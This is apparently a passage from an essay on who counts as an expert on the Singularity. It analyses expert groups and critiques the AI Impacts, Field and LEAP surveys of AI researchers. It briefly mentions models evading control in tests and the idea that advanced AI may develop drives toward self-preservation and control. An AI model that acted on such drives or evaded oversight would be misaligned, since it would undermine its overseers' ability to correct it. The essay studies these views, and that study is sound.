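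Collins himself is the model for interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to "talk the talk", as a review in American Scientist puts it, but could not do the experiments or the mathematics. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. Barish wanted to build detectors four kilometres long, and Collins argued that Barish had not learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype. Barish's project went ahead, and in 2015 an upgraded version of its detectors made the first observation of a gravitational wave. Collins could argue in the physicists' own terms, but the quality of his argument depended on the disaffected LIGO scientist he had learned it from.

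People who learn about AI by talking to people in the field are likely to absorb the opinions of whichever group they talk to. A reporter who spends two years among AI safety researchers will pick up their language and very likely their estimate of the danger. If she had spent those two years among economists, she might have become just as fluent but much less worried.

Collins and Evans think that people immersed in a field's conversation can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They suspect that this ability decays without regular contact, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their 2007 book, ranks knowledge gained only from reading a field's papers below this interactional expertise, because a reader may not know which papers the field considers important.

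No one has contributory expertise in intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. People have it in parts of the question, and someone has to combine what they know. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them learns to talk to the other. An economist who learns to talk with the engineers at an AI company could therefore do much of this work without becoming an engineer, and without the engineers learning any economics.

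### What each group knows

The table lists the groups whose members most often speak about the Singularity. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers chose for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

| Group | What its members know first-hand | What they usually lack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic machine-learning researchers | How models learn and where methods fail | Access to the largest unreleased models | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist |
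| Frontier-lab staff | Unreleased models, and how far AI speeds up their own work | Freedom to publish what they see | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic |
| AI safety researchers | How models evade control in tests, and the written case about superintelligence | Practice in studying how institutions use AI | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda |
| AI ethics researchers | The harm existing systems do to particular people | Experience with questions about far more capable systems | Timnit Gebru, computer scientist |
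| Philosophers | Whether a conclusion follows, and where a word changes its meaning | Measurements | David Chalmers |
| Economists | How research and investment turn into growth | Close knowledge of the models | Daron Acemoglu |
| Historians and sociologists of technology | How earlier inventions and promises turned out | A precedent for machines that design machines | David C. Brock, historian |
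| Futurists and inventors | Long runs of data on technology, and sometimes product design | A way to show that a trend will continue | Ray Kurzweil |
| Superforecasters | How to turn evidence into probabilities that hold up | Technical depth, and feedback on forecasts decades ahead | Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments |
| Famous people from other fields | Their own field | Any work on AI | Stephen Hawking |

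Chip designers and power engineers seldom take part in the debate as a group, though an intelligence explosion would depend on their industries.

The labels also hide a lot of variety. Bostrom, best known as a philosopher, lists a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI, and Chalmers took his doctorate in Hofstadter's research group. Clark was a technology journalist before working for AI companies, so he began with interactional expertise. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos divides AI specialists into those who work on symbolic AI, which runs on explicit rules and logic, and those who work on neural networks, which learn from data. Today's leading models are neural networks, so a professor who spent a career on symbolic AI may have little first-hand knowledge of them.

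Economists can contribute most on returns to research. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity, the progress made with a given amount of research effort, halves about every 13 years. But that estimate is based on human researchers. Staff at frontier labs can see what happens when AI does part of the research, but most of them have no training in fitting it into a model of growth. Economists may also limit how far ahead they look. Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects, so his figures are little help for questions about 2045.

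Fisher and Severini want to count people who study history as experts too. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about how technology changes, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether a machine can be intelligent. They describe a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the history of progress, while Modis sees the steep middle of an S-curve that will flatten. Training in machine learning would not help either of them win this argument. Still, Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the main questions as beyond scientific proof, because studies such as METR's can supply evidence on at least one of them. Historians can also extrapolate badly. Early in the twentieth century, Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted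 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to events, which few people in the other groups have ever had to do. But they earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions whose answers became known within months or a few years.

Deciding what to do about an unlikely disaster takes another skill. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, complains that well-qualified commentators on AI neglect the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A researcher may know exactly how a model works and still treat a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe as zero.

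### Hawking, Musk and the "expanding expert"

Some of the best-known warnings about AI came from people who had never built AI systems. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) put prestigious commentators' public statements from 2014 to 2018 in date order and traced their influence from the press into EU, UK and US policy documents. AI experts were largely absent from these debates. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) explains that the earlier study concerned Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and defines an "expanding expert" as a scientist who uses prestige from one field to become a spokesperson in another.

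Collins and Evans give a reason to discount outsiders' views on AI. They argue that scientists' beliefs about fields distant from their own nearly always come from simplified stories about science, so a physicist talking about AI is in much the same position as the rest of the public. Galanos adds that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge".

The lack of programming knowledge matters less than it seems to, because programming helps a person judge what current systems can do but is not much use for judging returns to research. Specialists were also closer to these warnings than Galanos's account suggests, and a famous person often brings a specialist's argument to a larger audience. Hawking published a widely read newspaper article on the subject in 2014 with Stuart Russell and two other co-authors. Musk endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in 2015 he helped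 found OpenAI, where he could easily talk to AI researchers.

How close people are to the work also affects how sure they sound. In the 2023 thesis, Galanos borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough. People who produce the knowledge behind a technology know its weak points and have some doubts. Those who are committed to the technology but don't produce the knowledge have the fewest doubts, and people who are alienated from it have the most. If this pattern holds, an AI company's investors would be more confident than its engineers. Galanos warns against applying the idea too literally, but it gives us a reason to prefer a hesitant engineer to a confident spokesperson. The 25 British-based specialists whom Galanos interviewed for the thesis were hesitant about many things, and they acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is.

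### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Reporters often quote AI safety and AI ethics researchers interchangeably as experts on the dangers of AI, but the two groups do different work. Safety researchers study how to prevent serious harm from advanced systems, often with loss of human control in mind. Ethics researchers mostly study harm that is already happening. Gebru, for example, helped show that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

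In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, and linked authors who had written papers together. They left out anyone with only one paper.

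The main result was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about half if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired off at random. The split is real, but the figure seems to describe only part of the field. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one across the divide, so 4.9 out of every 5.9, or 83 per cent, stayed within one camp. This matches the main result if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, who made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network.

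Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the camps as fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so the network would depend on a few well-connected people whatever its members studied. They acknowledge that co-authorship does not show who reads whom.

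The two camps disagree about priorities at least as much as about facts. Many ethics researchers object that a focus on remote catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. According to *ai risks* (2023), the historian Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. Someone could agree with both criticisms and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2060.

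Some ethics researchers do comment on how likely superintelligence is. Simon Coghlan, who lectures in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told The Conversation that there was little evidence of a devastating superintelligence coming soon, because generative AI makes pattern-based predictions about text. His claim depends on what AI systems can do and how fast they will improve. Ethics researchers have relevant knowledge of how systems fail in use, but machine-learning researchers and lab staff are better placed to judge those questions.

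### Who has studied the arguments

Many people who expect or fear a Singularity say that academic disagreement deserves little weight, because most academics have never studied the arguments. Critics answer that hardly anyone studies the arguments at length unless they are already sympathetic.

The advocates have a fair point about specialisation. A professor of computer vision who has never asked whether progress would speed up or stall once machines design machines is an expert on vision but has no special authority on that question. However, advocates can decide how much reading a critic must do to qualify. They can tell a critic who has read Good to read Chalmers, then Bostrom's book, then years of blog posts. If they keep adding to the list, the only people who qualify will be those who liked the material enough to keep reading.

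Some critics have nevertheless studied the arguments closely. Thorstad and Hanson have both argued in detail against a sudden intelligence explosion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* examines what would have to happen for a rogue AI to cause human extinction. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation critical of what it calls longtermist abstractions. They say they take long-term risks seriously but find "analytic weaknesses" in the extreme positions.

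The critics' complaint also has some merit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes its sceptical arguments from popular media and notes that scepticism has been discussed less than the risk itself. People sympathetic to the concern about risk seem to have done more of the writing. But people in every specialism choose it because they think it matters. Astrologers know the most about astrology, just as virologists know the most about viruses, so we can't tell from self-selection alone which of the two a field resembles.

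In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure how familiarity with the arguments relates to concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Field asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

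One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. In Field's detailed results, 21 per cent of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 per cent were unfamiliar with it, meaning they had never heard of it or had only heard of it. His abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by saying that only 21 per cent had heard of it. By the same measure, 43 per cent were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. The safety researchers knew the safety terms best and knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

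The answers formed two clusters. People with the first outlook regard future AI as a tool without goals of its own, think we can always turn it off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. People with the second expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned. Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended towards the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

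Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Even a much stronger correlation between reading the safety literature and worrying about AI would not show that the reading causes the worry. For example, 20 of 100 researchers might already be worried. If half of them and a tenth of the other 80 read the literature, and nobody changes their mind, 10 of the 18 readers will be worried (56 per cent), compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12 per cent). The gap exists only because the worried researchers were more likely to read the literature.

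The safety researchers in the survey fit either explanation. Their job requires them to know the terms, and few people would take it if they thought the risk was nonsense. Their average scores, such as 1.86, 4.29 and 3.57, are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field ran the survey.

Field also ran an experiment that might have separated the two explanations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. If people were sceptical only because they had never encountered the arguments, the warnings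 should have changed their opinions somewhat. But reading for a few minutes is much less than studying the arguments, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the result counts only slightly against the advocates.

Knowing the vocabulary is also different from having thought about the argument. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, yet 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. None of Field's nine statements was about an intelligence explosion, so his survey doesn't directly show whether people who know Good's argument are more likely to accept it.

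A university could test this properly by randomly assigning machine-learning students to spend a term either on the best papers for and against an intelligence explosion or on another course, then comparing the two groups' views a year later. Without such a test, it makes sense to give extra weight to people whose conclusions go against what we would expect from their surroundings. Thorstad spent several years at an Oxford institute where many colleagues took these risks very seriously, and he ended up arguing against the intelligence explosion. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, then left Google in 2023 worried about where they were leading. Even he doesn't attribute his fears entirely to expertise. Fisher and Severini report that he thinks optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he describes himself as "mildly depressed".

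## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Field received 111 replies. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has received several thousand, and its results get far more attention. According to the group's *FAQ* about its methods, the paper on its first survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. The group has published surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the last two and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

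Anyone who comes across a number from a survey like this can check whom the organisers asked, who answered, how the questions were worded, and how the organisers combined the answers into one number. It is best to check in that order, because good work at a later step can't correct an earlier mistake, such as surveying the wrong people or wording a question badly.

### Whom the organisers asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts sent its 2022 survey to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and its 2023 survey to about 20,000 who had published at five conferences and in a journal.

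AI Impacts didn't try to include economists, and its survey missed people at AI companies who don't publish. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its list of conferences still left out the main ones on AI ethics. This omission matters most for questions about which harms deserve concern, and less for questions about when machines will reach a given level of ability.

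An older survey drew on a more skewed sample. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups, and more than 40 per cent of their 170 replies came from people connected with conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Few people go to such a conference if they think AGI is centuries away. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by some date between 2040 and 2050, whereas the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave 2057 when asked in a similar way. The difference in samples may explain part of the gap, but so may the difference in definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly, as unaided machines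 that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Technical people's specialism seems to make little difference to the dates they give. In 2017 Toby Walsh put almost the same question to a wider range of AI experts, who said 2061, and to roboticists, who said 2065. Where people studied makes more difference. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected even odds of HLMI within 30 years, while those who took it in North America said 74 years. The gap had shrunk by 2023, when people educated in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everybody else. If a conference attracts more authors from Asia, a survey of its authors could therefore produce an earlier forecast even if nobody has changed their mind.

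### Who answered

The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016, 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. Low rates are normal for large surveys of busy people. They bias the results only if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarises the 2023 results. In a comment on it, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey. About 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If such people were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be 25 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 18 per cent. Another reader thought that even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress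 in AI and gave worried people no special reason to open it.

AI Impacts did more than most to limit non-response bias. Before its main 2023 survey, it offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied substantially more often, so AI Impacts then offered payment to everyone. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and women were 66 per cent as common. Authors with at least a thousand citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person on the survey's list.

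Mitchell told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most requests from strangers, and guessed that junior people, who get less email, would be more likely to answer. The figure for citations shows she was right, but the imbalance seems to have had little effect on the results. In the whole sample, 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59 per cent of those with a thousand citations and 56 per cent of those with ten thousand. The share was somewhat lower, at 48 per cent, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

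People who answered the survey may still differ in opinion from those who didn't, in ways unrelated to age, sex or citations. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he disliked their slant, so what lilly feared has happened at least once. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them shared Dietterich's objection and would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent, counting them would modestly lower the share who put it at 10 per cent or above, from 38 per cent to about 32. Nobody can do the same calculation for the people who never opened the survey.

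### What the question about an intelligence explosion said

Respondents read an argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could in less than five years cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast). Respondents then chose one of five bands for how likely they thought the argument was to be "broadly correct".

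The median answer was "about even chance" in all three surveys, but the full answers are more informative than the median. The 2016 answers come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, and the 2023 answers come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Answer | Midpoint of the band | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 90% | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 70% | 17% | 20% |
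| About even chance (41–60%) | 50% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 10% | 26% | 23% |

A journalist who adds up the bottom two rows for 2016 can write "Half of AI researchers doubt the intelligence explosion". A colleague who adds up the top three can write "Half of AI researchers give the intelligence explosion at least an even chance". Somebody who prefers an average can multiply each share by the midpoint of its band,

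0.12 × 90 + 0.17 × 70 + 0.21 × 50 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.26 × 10 = 43,

and write "AI researchers put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 43 per cent". All three would be accurate. An editor who wanted to sound sceptical could add that only 29 per cent leaned in favour.

The organisers themselves have described the results both ways. In 2017 they called explosive progress "possible but improbable", based on answers to two other questions. In a caption in the 2025 paper, they wrote that since 2016 a majority have thought a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI at least about as likely as not. The rounded figures for 2016 add up to exactly 50 per cent (12 + 17 + 21), so that year's result was a majority only if the unrounded total was above 50 per cent.

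The caption also differs from the question respondents answered. They judged an argument that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and a careful person might be 90 per cent sure that it could but only 30 per cent sure that it would. The argument was about the speed of technology in general and did not mention machines far more intelligent than people, so it is closer to Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity than to Good's.

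AI Impacts asked other respondents two clearer questions, both of which assume that HLMI exists. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty. The other question asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is nearly a definition of superintelligence. The median answers in 2023 were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

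The typical respondent doubts a sudden intelligence explosion but expects a slow one. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence, so he could count these respondents as mild supporters, while someone who thinks an explosion must finish within a couple of years could count them as sceptics.

Only 299 of the 2,778 researchers in the survey answered the question about the argument, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection of questions. It would therefore also be wrong to attribute these answers to all 2,778. With 299 responses, a percentage near 50 could easily be off by 6 points either way, so the small differences between 2016 and 2023 in the table may not reflect a real change in opinion.

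Another much-quoted result comes from a panel report on the future of AI research that AAAI published in March 2025. The panel, a new one since the AAAI panel that played down the intelligence explosion in 2009, asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76 per cent of the 475 respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely. Because the question was about current approaches, a researcher who expects AGI in 2032, after one more good idea, should also answer "unlikely". The result is therefore good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing in 2025, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of them don't expect AGI, and it provides very little evidence of how long they expected the search for the missing piece to take.

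### Tasks, jobs and two ways to ask for a date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked most respondents when HLMI would be feasible, and their combined answers give a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked the rest about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers give a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

An occupation is made of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. The gap was also over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it wasn't a fluke of one survey.

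Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but the second group answered other questions before giving a date for all jobs. They considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a machine doing a surgeon's work may well have made them more cautious. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in their preprint that people may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. Respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed not to.

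Raw answers from 2016 show how inconsistent these forecasts can be. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within twenty years was 10 per cent, but the median chance of all jobs being automated in that time was 0.01 per cent. Respondents also gave even odds of automating the job of AI researcher in 50 years, but even odds of HLMI in only 40, although HLMI includes everything AI researchers do. This makes it hard to use the survey to date an intelligence explosion, which depends above all on AI research.

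The dates also depend on a smaller change of wording. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both questions. In 2023, the first half's median answer put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 20 years away, but the second half gave it only a 30 per cent chance within 20 years. When Grace and colleagues combined each half's answers separately, the 50 per cent date was 17 years away for the first half and 34 for the second. They don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

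Most respondents seem to have worked out a date only when asked, and the wording of the question influenced their answers. This is understandable, since hardly anyone has a settled view on when machines will do everything. A ten-year difference between two surveys that used different wording is therefore not evidence that their respondents disagree.

Changes between surveys that used the same wording are more trustworthy. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50 per cent date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. The date for automating all jobs also moved, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts took names from four new sources in 2023, but people from those sources gave much the same dates for HLMI as people from the original two conferences. So the 2023 respondents, who answered after ChatGPT came out, did expect HLMI sooner than the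 2022 respondents, even if 2047 itself is not a reliable forecast.

### How the organisers combined the answers

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from the forecasts of individual respondents. Each person gave three numbers, such as 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set of three to get a probability for any year, then averaged the curves. The combined curve crosses 50 per cent in 2047.

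We need some rule for combining answers, because the obvious methods can go badly wrong. The mean number of years that respondents in 2023 gave for even odds of HLMI is 1,310, because a few people typed enormous numbers, while the median is 20. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but can produce a figure that nobody gave. If seven researchers out of ten give a 1 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2060, and the other three give 90 per cent, the mean is about 28 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, and would be the same whatever those three had answered.

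Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that opinions about jobs were sharply split. For 2080 and 2100, one large group thought the automation of all jobs almost impossible and another thought it almost certain. Adamczewski used medians and gave the questions about tasks and jobs equal weight, reasoning that they ask the same thing in two ways. This moves the 50 per cent date from 2047 to 2073, mostly because it includes the question about jobs.

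Neither date is the correct one. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is a better rule than the mean, and people who think that tasks and jobs differ have a reason to keep them separate. His better suggestion is to stop quoting a single year. On his figures, researchers gave a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, but even this range doesn't show how much they disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1 per cent and a quarter put it above 60 per cent.

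Graphs of the results can also hide the disagreement. The narrow shaded band around the published curve for 2023 shows how precisely AI Impacts knows the *average*. It is narrower than in 2022 because more people replied, not because they agreed more. A band wide enough to hold 95 per cent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. The researchers seem not to know how much they disagree, since 44 per cent thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

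People who quote the survey choose which results to report. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited it, seven of which gave a date for HLMI or for full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is about tasks and is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

### Why 3 per cent and 40 per cent can both be true

Survey results about catastrophe contrast even more strangely. Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and only about 3 per cent reportedly named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. People can therefore present the danger as a fringe or mainstream concern, depending on which survey they quote.

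The two results are consistent. A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next few centuries, and also see fake videos spreading in her country every week. She would name misinformation when UCL asks for her greatest worry, and answer 10 per cent when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction. That would put her among the 97 per cent in the first survey and the 40 per cent in the second.

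The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers worry about some dangers of AI but doubt much of the public concern about its future risks. Asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other danger on the list. A newspaper could still have taken a reassuring headline from the survey, because 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to a large extent, or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research.

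Open questions, like UCL's, show what is already on people's minds, but miss beliefs they don't think about much. Closed questions, like AI Impacts', show what people say about a danger once it is mentioned, and may create an opinion that wasn't there before. A respondent who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and 5 and 10 are convenient ones. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to influence this way, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

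AI Impacts tried three wordings of its question about extinction, each on a different random group:

| The question asked for the probability of | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

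The outcome in the second row is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Respondents still gave it higher numbers, probably because a definite cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. All three questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control of their future. Newspapers mostly reported a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which leaves out this milder outcome. They could equally have reported the mean of 16 per cent, which is about three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers.

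Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to those that require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that takes the danger of extinction from AI very seriously.

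Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She answered the charge of bias by saying she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

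Her reply is fair, but she could have answered some of the criticism better with the survey's own data. On the question that told respondents to assume HLMI, 38 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 41 to 51 per cent on the three questions without that instruction. If the instruction had inflated people's fears, the first figure should have been the highest. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, but the one that came closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, made people more pessimistic.

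Dietterich made a better point when he said that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts estimates that the typical person took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The survey measures how seriously AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe. For that purpose, it is enough that about half of them put the chance at 5 per cent or higher, however the question was worded. It would be a mistake to use the 5 per cent itself as an estimate of the danger, the way an insurer uses the probability of a house fire.

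### How old the answers are

The newest published responses to the AI Impacts survey are from October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, although the journal article is dated 2025. They put HLMI thirteen years earlier than the responses collected little more than a year before. Anyone who writes in late 2026 that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore reporting a three-year-old forecast, and the date researchers would give today could easily be a decade or more earlier.

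The answers about an intelligence explosion are probably less out of date. Despite enormous progress in AI between 2016 and 2023, the medians on those questions stayed the same, except that the chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50 to 60 per cent. Many researchers evidently came to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their minds about what would follow it.

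AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 it promised in its FAQ to release the results soon, but they do not seem to have appeared by December 2026. More recent opinions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts and skilled forecasters new questions every few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026.

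## Comparing the forecasts of different expert groups

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP puts the same questions to several professions at once, so its results can show whether they answer differently.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 experts are of the sort that policymakers tend to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. For comparison, the institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

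For most questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, and they explain their reasons in writing. In the first three rounds the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' typical respondent. Their forecasts are therefore less likely to be careless answers, though they may still be wrong.

### Four professions with similar forecasts

LEAP's first three rounds gave little support to the common assumptions that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry are optimistic. The institute compared every pair of professions on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about 20. A few of those 32 differences may be real, but Murphy and colleagues found that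 the gaps between professions were generally small.

However, two of the professional categories are very mixed. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average is a poor guide to what people at the frontier labs think. The policy experts came from organisations as different as AI Now, which mostly studies the harm AI companies currently do, and GovAI, which focuses on more advanced systems. If analysts at one expected fast progress and analysts at the other slow progress, their average could easily be close to the economists'.

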